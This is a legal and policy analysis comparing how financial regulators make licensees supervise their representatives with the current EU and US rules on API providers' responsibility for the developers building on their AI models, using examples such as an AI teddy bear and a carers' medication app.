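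An insurer has few MGAs, so it can visit them. Independent agents are far more numerous, and they also recommend competitors' products. The NAIC's Model Regulation 275 addresses this problem for annuities, contracts in which a buyer typically hands over savings in return for income later. Retired people often buy annuities, some of which carry heavy charges for early withdrawal. According to RegEd's *The New Best Interest Standard for Annuity Sales*, the 2020 revision requires insurers to run a system for supervising sellers' recommendations. It also forbids an insurer from issuing an annuity unless it has a reasonable basis to believe the product would meet the buyer's needs. NAIC (2025) reports that nearly every state has adopted some version of the regulation.

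Each insurer has to supervise only the recommendations of its own annuities. If an agent considers products from five companies and recommends company C's, C reviews the sale and the other four don't. C doesn't have to judge whether company D's annuity would have been better. But C ought to flag an application from an 82-year-old who wants to lock up 90% of her savings for ten years, whoever the agent is and whoever else he works for.

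C may hire another firm to do the reviewing, such as the broker-dealer the agent works through. C must monitor that firm, audit it where appropriate, and obtain a certificate from a senior manager every year that the firm is doing the work properly. If the review still fails, C has to put things right and the state can penalise it. Insurers and regulators have found this hard to apply. *Regulators near completion of guidance on compliance with annuity rules* (Hilton, 2025) describes more than a year of work on guidance for insurers that rely on third parties.

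C can miss a bad recommendation because it sees only what the agent sends. If he falsely writes that the 82-year-old has another $2 million in the bank, the application looks fine. The regulation therefore has insurers look for bad recommendations through methods such as customer surveys, interviews and confirmation letters, and lets them check only a sample. Similarly, an API provider could read every word of a toymaker's system prompt and still not know that the toymaker was selling the bear to four-year-olds.

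### The FCA's review of delegated authority

In Britain, an insurer uses "delegated authority" when it lets another firm accept risks or settle claims on its behalf. More than 350 managing general agents (MGAs) operate in the UK and write more than 10% of its £47 billion general insurance market, according to Bolivar (2026) in *MGA paper just got riskier for brokers amid FCA governance push*.

The FCA started with claims, examining 23 insurers for *Home and travel claims handling arrangements* (2025). All of them outsourced at least some of their claims work. Five, all heavy outsourcers, had limited control over the outside firms or material weaknesses in overseeing them. Six had no written framework for oversight, and the FCA saw customers of those six getting poor results, including long waits for settlement. Oversight was weak at these insurers even though they knew who was doing the work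 and had a contractual right to inspect it.

The FCA's *Regulatory Priorities* (2026) for insurance, published in February, widened the work to cover different models of delegated authority and how the firms involved are paid. The review was due to start in the second quarter, with findings planned for early 2027. Insurance Post's *FCA insists delegated authority review isn't challenge to MGAs* reported a July speech in which Andrew Ruddle of the FCA tried to reassure the industry by presenting the review as an attempt to understand the sector. *FCA outlines next steps with delegated authority deep dive* (Hughes, 2026) reported that by October the regulator was sending out a request for information.

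In May, Hughes (2026) reported in *PRA warns insurers over MGA optimism and oversight gaps* that the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises insurers' financial soundness, had also warned insurers against overly optimistic assumptions about MGAs and raised concerns about their oversight. Insurers already seem to be reacting, and Bolivar expects more of them to demand audited data on claims handling before renewing an MGA's authority. He also cites a white paper by the IT company Intersys, which found that more than 80% of MGAs use AI but only 52% have a formal framework for governing it. When an MGA handles claims with a model bought from another company, the insurer relies on that company but may have no contract with it.

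### One adviser with two licensees

Insurance law can usually match a sale to one insurer because the policy names the company. Bad advice doesn't come with a company's name on it, but Australia has a rule for advisers who work under several licences. Under section 916C of the Corporations Act, each licensee must first consent to the adviser's work for the others, unless they all belong to the same corporate group. Under section 917C, if the adviser's conduct falls within the business she does for only one licensee, that licensee is responsible. If it falls within the business she does for several, they are jointly and severally responsible. If it falls outside what any of them authorised, they are all responsible.

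Suppose Priya advises on life insurance for a licensee called Harbour and on shares for another called Summit. Both have also authorised her to advise on pensions. She gives one client three pieces of bad advice, and each costs him A$90,000.

First she tells him to cancel his life and illness cover before the replacement starts, and he has a stroke in between. Only Harbour authorised her to advise on that, so Harbour owes him A$90,000. Then she moves his pension into a fund that is far too risky for him. Both licensees authorised pension advice, so he can claim the A$90,000 from either, and the one that pays can try to get a share back from the other. Finally she persuades him to speculate on currency options, which neither licensee allows, and he can again claim the full amount from either.

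Harbour pays for currency options it never authorised, which may seem unfair, but if neither licensee were responsible, a client whose adviser had two licensees would be worse off than one whose adviser had only one. Harbour also agreed to share the adviser with Summit, so it had a chance to ask what else she was doing. The disclosure exception is also narrower when there are two licensees, because section 917D, as published by AustLII, applies only if her conduct was outside the authority of both.

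No API provider gets the chance Harbour had, because a developer can open accounts with five providers in an afternoon without telling any of them about the others.

### Routing services

Many developers let a routing service, such as OpenRouter, choose the model for each request. The developer has one account with the service, which forwards each request to one of many companies' models. It may choose by price or speed, or switch to another provider's model if the first provider's servers are down.

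If a developer pays a router to find the best model at the lowest price, and the router favors no provider, it resembles a broker acting for the buyer. If a provider lets the router sign up customers whom the provider never vets, the router decides whose business the provider takes on, as a managing general agent (MGA) does. The rules for MGAs would then be a sensible starting point. Under them, the provider would inspect how the router accepts customers, have access to its records, and forbid it to pass the business on through another reseller. Many routers probably do some of both jobs, as insurance sellers do.

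### Three ways to divide responsibility

An application helps carers manage their elderly relatives' medicines. Provider A's model summarises the patient's medical notes. Provider B's model answers the carer's questions using that summary. When B is down, a router sends the questions to provider C. All three providers receive the same system prompt, which includes an instruction never to send users to a pharmacist, because the developer wants them to stay in the app.

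Things can go wrong in at least three ways:

- B's model invents a dose, and the patient ends up in hospital.
- B's model correctly answers a question about mixing two drugs but, following the system prompt, leaves out the advice to check with a pharmacist, and the patient is harmed.
- The developer has told A's model to keep summaries under 50 words. It leaves out a penicillin allergy, and B's model then suggests asking the doctor about amoxicillin, which is a kind of penicillin. A's summary was accurate as far as it went, and B's answer was reasonable for a patient with no known allergy.

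**Responsibility per request.** The simplest rule is that the provider whose model produced the harmful output is responsible for it. Insurance treats independent agents this way. Under this rule, B is clearly responsible for the invented dose. The system prompt case is also fairly clear. A and C received the same instruction, but nothing their models produced hurt anyone, so only B owes compensation. If the router had happened to send that question to C, C would have owed it instead. This looks arbitrary in a single case, but over many requests each provider's share of the claims should roughly follow its share of the traffic, and so its share of the fees.

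A and C may also be at fault. All three providers are in the position of insurers who had been told about the problem. If the law gave providers a duty to supervise, a regulator could penalise all three for leaving the account open with that instruction in it, whoever paid the patient.

The rule depends on knowing which model produced the output, and the carer can't find that out. The developer or router would have to record the time, the user's session and the model used. The record needn't include what anyone typed, so a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider doesn't store inputs and outputs, would not prevent this. The rule doesn't help with the missed allergy, because neither provider is responsible if neither output was harmful by itself. The patient can then claim only against the developer.

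That might be the right result. A similar problem arises when an independent agent sells a home policy from one company that excludes floods and a flood policy from another that excludes basements. If the basement floods, neither insurer has broken a promise, and the homeowner's complaint is against the agent who combined the policies. The developer likewise decided to limit the summary to 50 words and to show B's model nothing else.

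Australia uses joint responsibility when it can't match the conduct to one licensee. Under this alternative, A, B and C would all be responsible for everything the application did. The patient with the allergy could claim the full loss from any of them, and nobody would need to work out which model was at fault before he was paid.

This would be very hard on small suppliers. Suppose the application makes a million requests a month at half a cent each, and C handles a thousand of them, earning $5 a month. If A and B were insolvent or out of reach in another country, C could owe $2 million for a mistake in a conversation it never took part in. C would sensibly refuse to serve any application that used other companies' models. Requiring consent, as section 916C does, would at least let C know the risk it was taking. But it would also let a large provider refuse to share its customers with smaller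 rivals, which seems a large drawback in a solution to a problem of proof. Also, when all three are responsible, each may rely on the other two to do the checking.

Before launch, the developer could instead be required to name one lead provider that accepts responsibility in writing for the whole application. The carer would then know whom to claim against. The lead provider would have a reason to ask which other models the application used, and could require the developer to tell it before adding another. It could also insist on seeing the summaries that A's model wrote, which no provider would otherwise have much reason to read alongside B's answers.

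British insurance offers a limited precedent. Firms that design a product together may appoint one of them to be responsible for complying with the FCA's product design rules, according to Pro Global's *What the FCA's Simplification Reforms Recognise About the MGA Model*. But the FCA refused to let an MGA be the product's sole manufacturer. A regulator could treat routers in the same way. A router is well placed to help with supervision because it can monitor all the traffic that passes through it. But many routers could not pay a large claim, and naming one as the lead would let the better-funded providers behind it avoid responsibility.

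The main difficulty is finding a provider willing to be the lead. The lead would be responsible for outputs from rivals' models, which it can't test properly and which may change without notice, and it would have to charge for taking on that risk. A carers' app with 500 users might not find a lead it could afford. I expect the cost would be out of proportion to the danger for most applications, so a lead makes more sense for the few that can do serious harm to people who can't protect themselves.

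For everything else, the best starting point is probably to hold each provider responsible for the requests its model handled, and to hold all of a developer's providers jointly responsible if the developer has no record of which model produced the answer. Providers would then have a good reason to require record-keeping in their contracts and check that it happens. The developer would be responsible for harm like the missed allergy, which is fair as long as it can afford to pay for it.

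## What the law now asks of API providers

As of December 2026, neither EU nor American law appears to make API providers generally responsible for their customers' applications, or to impose a general duty to supervise them. The EU requires providers to give information to the firms that build on their models, and from 9 December providers may also have to compensate people hurt by a defect in the model itself. American courts have let some claims against suppliers proceed, but on narrower grounds than those that make a licensee responsible for its representatives.

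The EU's 2024 AI Act uses "provider" for anyone who puts an AI model or system on the market under their own name, so the toymaker is a provider too. In this report, "API provider" means only the company that runs the model.

### Article 53: information goes to the developer

Article 53 applies to general-purpose models, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* defines, as a rule of thumb, as models that can generate language, images or video and took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) to train. The API provider must give the toymaker documentation on what the model is meant for, its acceptable use policies, how to build it into a product and what kind of data it was trained on. The provider must also keep a technical file for the EU's AI Office, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These obligations began on 2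 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the obligations began have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 53 requires API providers to give information to their customers, whereas in finance most of the information goes from the representative to the licensee. An API provider could therefore comply with article 53 by sending excellent documentation to customers it knew nothing about.

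The Act places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. They must assess and reduce EU-wide risks, including risks from how people use the model, and must report serious incidents. A provider might therefore have to watch its customers for signs of, say, large-scale hacking, but one toymaker's misbehaving bear is unlikely to count as an EU-wide risk. The Commission has begun to use its powers over these providers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed afterwards.

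Supervision is also divided between regulators. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, the AI Office has exclusive charge of AI systems built on a general-purpose model mainly where the same company or group makes both the system and the model. If the toymaker and the API provider are unrelated, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the bear. The FCA, by contrast, can examine a licensee's file on a representative and the representative's clients in the same investigation.

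### Article 25: the customer becomes responsible

Suppose a start-up uses a general-purpose model to build an application that ranks job applicants. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use and places most of its demanding requirements, such as risk management, testing and human oversight, on the provider of a high-risk system.

Article 25 determines who counts as the provider. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list the ways another firm can take on the provider's obligations. It can put its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The start-up has done the last of these if it turned a general-purpose system into a recruitment tool. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. The customer's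 actions therefore release the supplier, whereas under attribution a representative's actions make the licensee responsible.

The supplier still has to help. The July amendments specify that this includes providing technical documentation, a warning about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. They also made a failure to help punishable by a fine, which under the Act's general scale can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a supplier owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. As in *Kession*, the firm that writes the exclusion has less to do afterwards, and a start-up that ignores it has to manage without the firm's help.

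The Commission's draft would make it harder for companies to rely on exclusions. If a company presents its system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, the draft treats the system as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the company's examples or marketing promoted them. That is stricter than the British rule, under which a licensee can rely on a clause its representative's clients never saw. However, the draft isn't binding, and this part concerns complete AI systems, so it may not cover a company that sells only access to a model.

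For suppliers of a model alone, the relevant rule is article 25(4), to which the amendments added the words "AI model". The supplier and the maker of the high-risk system must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the maker will get. Article 25(4) has no exception for suppliers that prohibit high-risk uses. If the start-up breaks the usage policy and never tells the API provider what it is building, it isn't clear how the two could have made the agreement, or whether the provider is at fault for not having one. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on article 25, which may settle this.

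None of article 25 applies yet. The amendments moved the start date for uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028. Even then, the bear would be high-risk only if its AI counted as a safety component (or as a regulated product in its own right) and the toy needed an outside safety assessment. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments exclude AI used only for purposes such as convenience or user assistance, but still include AI whose failure would endanger people's health. A toymaker would say that the bear's conversation is a convenience, but a bear that told a child to eat washing-up tablets might endanger the child's health.

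One new rule, which has applied since 2 December 2026, comes closer to supervision. It bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this and systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly do it and lack reasonable safeguards. The safeguards must address foreseeable misuse and correct misuse that people report. According to the recitals, the explanatory text at the front of the regulation, a company that keeps control of its system through a platform or web interface may also have to follow cases of misuse. The rule covers one kind of harm and concerns the system's safeguards, so a company can comply without vetting its customers. But unlike article 53, it can oblige a company to act on what users do with its product after the sale.

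### When a customer's fine-tuning makes it the provider

A customer that fine-tunes a model might create something quite different from the original. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the customer becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. The indicator of a significant change is whether the fine-tuning used more than one third of the computation that trained the original.

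If a model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is a third of that, or 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the toymaker fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens (roughly word-sized pieces of text) of friendly bear dialogue, about 75 novels' worth, and goes through the data three times. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token. If the model has 200 billion active parameters, the job takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^7), or 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP. The toymaker would have to do this about 280,000 times to reach the threshold.

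Customers usually don't know how much computation trained the original model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that they can then use a third of the Act's general thresholds instead. For a model with systemic risk, that means a third of 10^25 FLOP, and the toymaker would still need about 93,000 of its fine-tuning jobs to reach that. A customer that crossed the threshold would only have to document its own changes and new training data, unless the model posed systemic risk, in which case the heavier obligations would also apply.

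The threshold spares small firms paperwork but measures danger poorly. Williams and colleagues cite research showing that developers can cheaply remove a model's safety training while keeping most of its abilities. Another study they cite found that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Fine-tuning on the toymaker's 75 novels of bear dialogue could do that while staying far below the threshold.

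Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) considers who is responsible below the threshold, a question neither the Act nor the guidelines answer. It concludes that the original provider probably remains responsible for keeping the model's documentation up to date, even for changes it didn't make, unless the customer releases the modified model under its own name. Yet the Act doesn't oblige the customer to tell the provider about those changes. Orrick therefore advises providers to use their contracts to require prompt reports of fine-tuning, secure audit rights, limit permitted changes and recover any fines the customer causes.

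Those terms look a lot like a licensee's contract with its representative, because in both cases one firm has to answer to a regulator for another's work. But article 53 makes the provider responsible only for the paperwork, and it gives no remedy to a family hurt by the fine-tuned bear.

### The model as a defective component

The family's best claim in the EU will often be under the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Bears sold before then stay under the 1985 directive.

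A manufacturer has to pay for the harm its defective product causes, even if it was careful. The new directive expressly counts software as a product, including software used over the internet. It also covers components, which can be software or digital services that the product needs in order to work. If a defect in the API provider's model makes the bear defective, the family can claim from the toymaker or the provider. The two are jointly and severally liable, and neither can use a contract to escape its liability to the family. If the toymaker is outside the EU, the family can also claim against the importer.

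This goes a long way towards attribution, and in some respects further than financial law. The injured person needn't have bought anything or relied on any advice, so a visiting cousin could claim. If the model was defective anyway, the provider cannot defend itself by showing that the toymaker broke its usage policy. But the directive doesn't treat the toymaker's conduct as the provider's. If the model works properly and the toymaker puts it in a dangerous toy, only the toymaker is liable.

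A component maker also has a defence if the defect came from the finished product's design or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. A system prompt is arguably such an instruction. In the carers' app described earlier, the developer told every model never to send users to a pharmacist. The provider whose model followed that instruction would probably rely on this defence, although the patient could reply that a safe model should have refused. A licensee whose representative gave the same advice would have no such defence.

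The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data. Unlike the financial rules, it doesn't cover money lost through bad advice, so it wouldn't apply to an app that told a pensioner to buy a worthless bond.

The hardest question may be whether a chatbot's answer is part of the product. Under the directive's recitals, information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader was hurt, but the court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the advice was separate from the paper it was printed on. An API provider could make the same argument about a sentence spoken by a toy bear. I think the family has the better argument,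 since the software generated the sentence and the fault is in the software, but no court has decided this yet under the new directive.

Proof will also be difficult. A court can order a company to disclose evidence it holds, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A provider with a zero data retention contract doesn't hold the conversation, so failing to produce it doesn't trigger this presumption. The family can instead rely on a presumption for technically complex cases, but they still have to show that a defect was likely. The Commission had also proposed a directive to help people bring negligence claims over AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

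### Workday as its customers' agent

An argument in American law reverses the licensee model. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's personnel software to screen applicants, and he was rejected every time. He sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

Workday replied that it wasn't the employer. But federal job discrimination laws also apply to an employer's "agent". In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco held that Workday could be one, because its customers had allegedly handed it the job of deciding whom to reject, which employers traditionally do themselves. A company that only supplied a spreadsheet for filtering applicants would not be an agent, since the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision. She rejected Mobley's other theory, that Workday was an employment agency.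 In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed for a nationwide group of applicants aged 40 and over. Both rulings let claims go ahead without deciding whether the software discriminated.

In *Mobley*, unlike in the licensee model, the supplier is the agent and its customers give it authority. The supplier is directly liable for what it did with that authority, and its customers may be liable as well.

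The theory suits an AI company whose product makes decisions that the law regulates, and California's civil rights regulations now define an employer's agent in a similar way. It is much less useful to the parents of the child with the bear, because it depends on a statute that covers agents and the toymaker hasn't delegated any legal duty to the API provider. It is also unclear how far up the supply chain the theory applies. If a recruitment start-up's software sends each CV to an API provider's model with instructions on how to score it, the start-up resembles Workday, but the API provider may be more like the supplier of the spreadsheet.

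### Chatbot lawsuits and the law on operators

The leading American case on suppliers of parts for a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. She sued the company and Google, where Character.AI's founders had begun the work behind its model. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed, a distinction close to the one the European court drew in the horseradish case. The judge also allowed the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component.

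In January 2026 the companies and the family told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury considered Google's role, and a trial judge's preliminary ruling doesn't bind other courts. Under the usual American rule, a component maker is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in fitting it into a product and this made the product defective. An API provider that only opened an account for the toymaker would have a good defence to the second claim, but the defence would be weaker if the provider had sent engineers to help design the bear's personality. The rule therefore gives a cautious provider some reason to stay out of its customers' design work, even where its help would make the product safer. Most of the other prominent suits, including those over ChatGPT, are against companies that run their own chatbots, so they don't test whether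 a supplier is responsible for another company's chatbot.

State legislatures have mostly placed duties on the firm that offers the chatbot to the public. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to the "operator" of a companion chatbot, the person who makes it available to users in the state. The operator must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. At least every three hours, it must also remind users it knows to be children that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also binds operators, and the state's attorney general enforces it. If a talking bear counted as a companion chatbot, the toymaker would be its operator. Neither law would require the API provider to check that the toymaker had a procedure for users who talk about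 suicide.

Under California's AB 316, also in force since January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system alleged to have caused harm cannot defend themselves by saying that the AI acted autonomously. This applies to both the toymaker and the API provider, but each can still argue that the other caused the harm.

Two bills in the US Senate would divide responsibility in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue the developer for defective design or missing warnings. A deployer (the firm that uses the system or offers it to others) would take on the developer's liability if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. This resembles article 25, except that an injured person could claim damages. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June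 2025, would protect developers from many claims when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their AI to serve a client, if the developers publish certain information about the model. The professional would remain responsible to the client. Both bills will lapse unless Congress enacts them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

### Regulating the supplier or the developer

This leaves open where to put any new obligations. Most of Williams and colleagues' reasoning about developers who modify models also applies to a toymaker who uses a model unchanged.

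Rules placed directly on downstream developers would let a regulator act against the firm that created the danger, without waiting for the API provider. Well-meaning developers would also know what to check, and the regulator could identify developers through a simple register. But the number of developers would make this approach difficult. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from about 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. That is more than half the number of appointed representatives in the UK. Small firms would find compliance expensive, and some would leave the market or ignore the rules.

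Rules on the API provider would reach the same developers through a few large companies that can afford the work. The provider can screen customers, monitor use and restrict which modifications it allows, and several providers already do some of this. There are also serious objections. A provider that is penalised for its customers' mistakes might forbid useful modifications, or store people's conversations for long periods to prove that it monitored them. A company could avoid a ban on training with certain data by setting up a separate firm to do the training. Developers who download an open model are beyond the provider's control, and those who use an API may still hide what they are doing. If the provider failed to act, the regulator would have no direct power over the developer.

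Courts could instead apply ordinary negligence law, alongside voluntary guidance on good practice. This would avoid burdening firms that never hurt anyone, but a claimant would have to prove what went wrong inside a model that only the companies understand.

Williams and colleagues expect rules on providers to be necessary, and they also recommend voluntary guidance. They would add duties for developers only if harm continued. Even then, the duties would apply only to a developer that started with a regulated model and either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had other reason to believe that its changes created an unacceptable risk. That developer would have to register and show that the risk was under control. This test is better than one based on computing power because it would catch someone who uses little computing power to strip out the safety training. But it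 relies on developers to admit what they know, and it would miss the toymaker who damages the safeguards by accident.

Financial regulation addresses the strongest objection that Williams and colleagues raise to regulating only the supplier. A British representative who goes beyond the business its licensee accepted is usually committing a crime, so the authorities can pursue it directly as well as through the licensee. An AI law that copied the licensee's duties without some equivalent way to pursue API customers directly would have the weakness that Williams and colleagues describe.

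### Comparison with the licensee's obligations

The table takes the position of an API provider that sells access to its model and has no other part in the customer's application.

| Rule | Is the API provider responsible to people harmed by the application? | Must it supervise the developer? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial licensee rules, for comparison | Yes, for the representative's conduct, with limits that vary by country | Yes | In force |
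| AI Act, article 53 | No | No, but it must supply documentation | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| AI Act, article 25 | No | No, but it must help the maker of a high-risk system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act ban on non-consensual intimate images | Not under the Act itself | Only through safeguards against misuse, if what it sells counts as an AI system | In force since 2 December 2026 |
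| Product Liability Directive | Yes, if a defect in its model made the product defective | No | Covers products sold from 9 December 2026 |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Possibly, if customers delegated a regulated decision to it | No | Preliminary rulings only |
| American component claims | Possibly, if the model was defective or it helped to integrate it | No | *Garcia* settled before trial |
| California and New York chatbot laws | No, they bind the operator | No | In force |
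| AI LEAD Act | Yes, for its own defective design or warnings | No | Bill |

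## Admitting and removing representatives and developers

A financial licensee has to check its representatives before they start, tell the regulator about them, and report when they leave. An API provider, by contrast, can comply with most of the laws now in force without knowing who its customers are or what they sell.

### Joining a licensee

Suppose the Leeds adviser wants to move to a new licensee. To check that she is solvent and suitable, the licensee will normally look at her accounts, qualifications, complaints history and other businesses, and ask why she is leaving. If it is satisfied, it signs the contract and the written acceptance, and notifies the FCA at least 30 days before the appointment begins.

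The FCA approves individuals who hold certain roles at a representative, including many who deal with customers, but it doesn't approve the representative's appointment. About 38,000 people need this approval, according to HM Treasury, although a licensed firm can certify its own staff for many of the same jobs. The government wants to end this difference by having licensees check their representatives' people too, and the FCA could make a senior manager at each licensee responsible for overseeing them. The change would save a lot of paperwork, but it would also remove an outside check and leave more of the judgement to a firm that earns money from each appointment.

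The client's main protection at this stage is the Financial Services Register, a public database where she can look up an adviser and see which licensee is responsible for him. For some kinds of business, a representative is exempt from needing a licence only once the register lists him. HM Treasury wants to move those conditions, and the detailed requirements for the contract, from legislation into FCA rules.

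An American salesperson also has to pass exams. Anyone can take the first, a general test on the securities industry, but she needs a firm to sponsor her for the second, such as the Series 7, which covers most kinds of securities. The firm then files a Form U4, which lists ten years of jobs along with any criminal charges, customer complaints, regulatory penalties and recent bankruptcies. The firm must investigate her character and experience and check that the form is accurate, and she usually has to give fingerprints. She can't sell anything until FINRA and the relevant states have registered her.

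In Australia, a new adviser must generally have a degree, pass an exam and complete a year of supervised work. A licensee recruiting an experienced adviser must ask the adviser's previous licensees for references, and they must reply. EU countries keep public registers of tied agents and can admit only people of good repute who know the business to them.

### Leaving a licensee

When a British licensee ends a representative's appointment, it must tell the FCA, and tell her in writing that she has lost her exemption. It must also make sure that somebody finishes any outstanding work for her clients. She must then stop doing regulated business, find another licensee or get her own licence. The old licensee remains responsible for accepted business she did before she left.

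The American system keeps a better record of why people leave. Within 30 days of a salesperson's departure, the firm must file a Form U5 stating whether she resigned, was allowed to resign or was dismissed, and why. She gets a copy. If the firm later discovers that she had been stealing, it has to amend the form. Her next employer can read it, and the public can see much of her record on BrokerCheck, a free FINRA website. Most records stay there for ten years after someone leaves the industry, and some serious penalties stay permanently. FINRA can also discipline her for two years after she leaves, so resigning before an investigation starts does not by itself protect her.

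These forms are useful only if firms fill them in candidly. A firm that calls someone dishonest may have to defend a defamation claim, so its lawyers will prefer bland wording. In 2007, New York's highest court gave firms complete protection from such claims over statements on a Form U5, but many other states protect only statements made in good faith. Complete protection makes firms more candid but leaves a representative with little remedy against a malicious employer.

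Regulators can also ban people. FINRA can bar a salesperson from working for any of its members. The FCA can prohibit someone from regulated work, and ignoring the prohibition is a crime. Licensed firms must take reasonable care not to give a prohibited person that work. But a person barred from broker-dealers can sometimes still sell insurance, which other regulators oversee. Many American salespeople with records of misconduct are never barred, and some find jobs at other firms.

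### Who may appoint representatives

Licensees themselves face much less scrutiny. Under current British law, any authorised firm may appoint representatives without further permission from the FCA. A small mortgage broker may treat its own customers well but not know how to supervise thirty other brokers, and the FCA has no separate opportunity to check this before the broker takes them on.

HM Treasury's February 2026 consultation proposed that licensees should need a separate permission to appoint representatives. The FCA could grant it with conditions, refuse it, or later narrow or withdraw it, without taking away the firm's licence for its own business. The proposal is modelled on a permission that Parliament introduced in 2023 for firms that approve other companies' financial advertising. A firm that appointed representatives without the new permission would be breaking the rules, but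 its representatives would keep their exemption. HM Treasury thought it disproportionate to make a representative a lawbreaker because its licensee lacked a permission.

The law would treat existing licensees as already having the permission, so they wouldn't have to apply for it, though it might limit firms that have only introducers to appointing more introducers. This would avoid disrupting about 34,000 representatives. But the evidence of harm that prompted the reform came from existing licensees, and they would go through no new check unless the FCA chose to look at them.

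The consultation closed on 9 April 2026, and the government soon included the permission in the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which it introduced in the House of Lords. Linklaters expected Parliament to pass the Bill by the end of the year if time allowed (*Parliament introduces wide-ranging Bill to reform UK financial services regulation*). Most of the Bill will take effect only on dates the Treasury sets, so licensees don't need the permission yet.

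To get an equivalent permission, an API provider would have to show that it can oversee developers, which is a separate question from whether its model is safe. A cloud reseller or routing service might need the permission even if it had never trained a model. However, if the law treated existing providers as approved, the companies that already have most of the developers would not have to show that they can oversee them.

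### The withdrawal rate

The FCA can't formally refuse to let a licensee appoint a representative, but it can ask difficult questions about the appointment notice until the licensee withdraws it. The FCA publishes how often this happens and how often applications to approve individuals fail.

| Year | Appointment notices withdrawn | Individual applications rejected, withdrawn or refused |
|---|---|---|
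| 2021 | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| 2022 | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| 2023 | 5.9% | 6.5% |
| 2024 | 3.7% | 3.5% |

The FCA introduced tougher rules for licensees in December 2022 and aimed to raise both rates in the short to medium term, as a sign that it was checking more carefully. Both rose sharply in 2023 but fell back in 2024. The FCA interpreted the fall as a sign that licensees were doing better checks before they applied. Either explanation could be right, but if a rise and a fall both count as success, the rates are not a very useful measure.

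The withdrawal rate doesn't show how many unsuitable representatives are admitted. Suppose licensees submit 1,000 notices, 100 of them for unsuitable representatives, and withdraw 40 of those 100 after the FCA asks questions. The withdrawal rate is 4%, and 60 unsuitable representatives are admitted. The next year, the licensees check more carefully, so only 40 of the 1,000 are unsuitable, and they withdraw all 40 after the FCA's questions. The rate is 4% again, but no unsuitable representatives are admitted. A firm may also withdraw a notice because it filled in the new form badly or because the deal fell through. It would be more useful to know how many of the representatives admitted each year later caused serious complaints.

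Figures from API providers would be equally ambiguous. A provider that reported rejecting 4% of new developers might have excellent checks, or it might have many spammers among its applicants.

### Opening a developer account

In early 2026, the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, tried the AI equivalent of becoming a licensee's representative by signing up for developer access with OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich published the results on 2 March as *How AI models not for kids are ending up in toys*. According to Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Anthropic also asked how the group intended to use its models and whether the product was for minors.

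They then built a chatbot that imitated a children's teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the three as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. One of them was the only company that had asked about children at sign-up. Such a question is useful only if the answer leads to something, such as a human review or a stricter contract, and if lying carries some penalty. An American salesperson, for example, can lose her career for lying on her Form U4.

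These bears were simulations, and no children used them. The test therefore measures only how easily a developer gets in, and a provider might still catch a real toy after a month of conversations with four-year-olds. OpenAI's reply to PIRG relied on this kind of later detection, citing its policies, its action against developers who break them, and its classifiers (programs that flag harmful text). But if a provider relies on catching problems later, some children will talk to the toy first.

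Google's rules forbid developers from using its AI in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys whose makers claimed they used Google's Gemini. The makers may have been lying, or using the name for marketing. Google will struggle to tell whether such claims are true if it doesn't ask developers what they are building.

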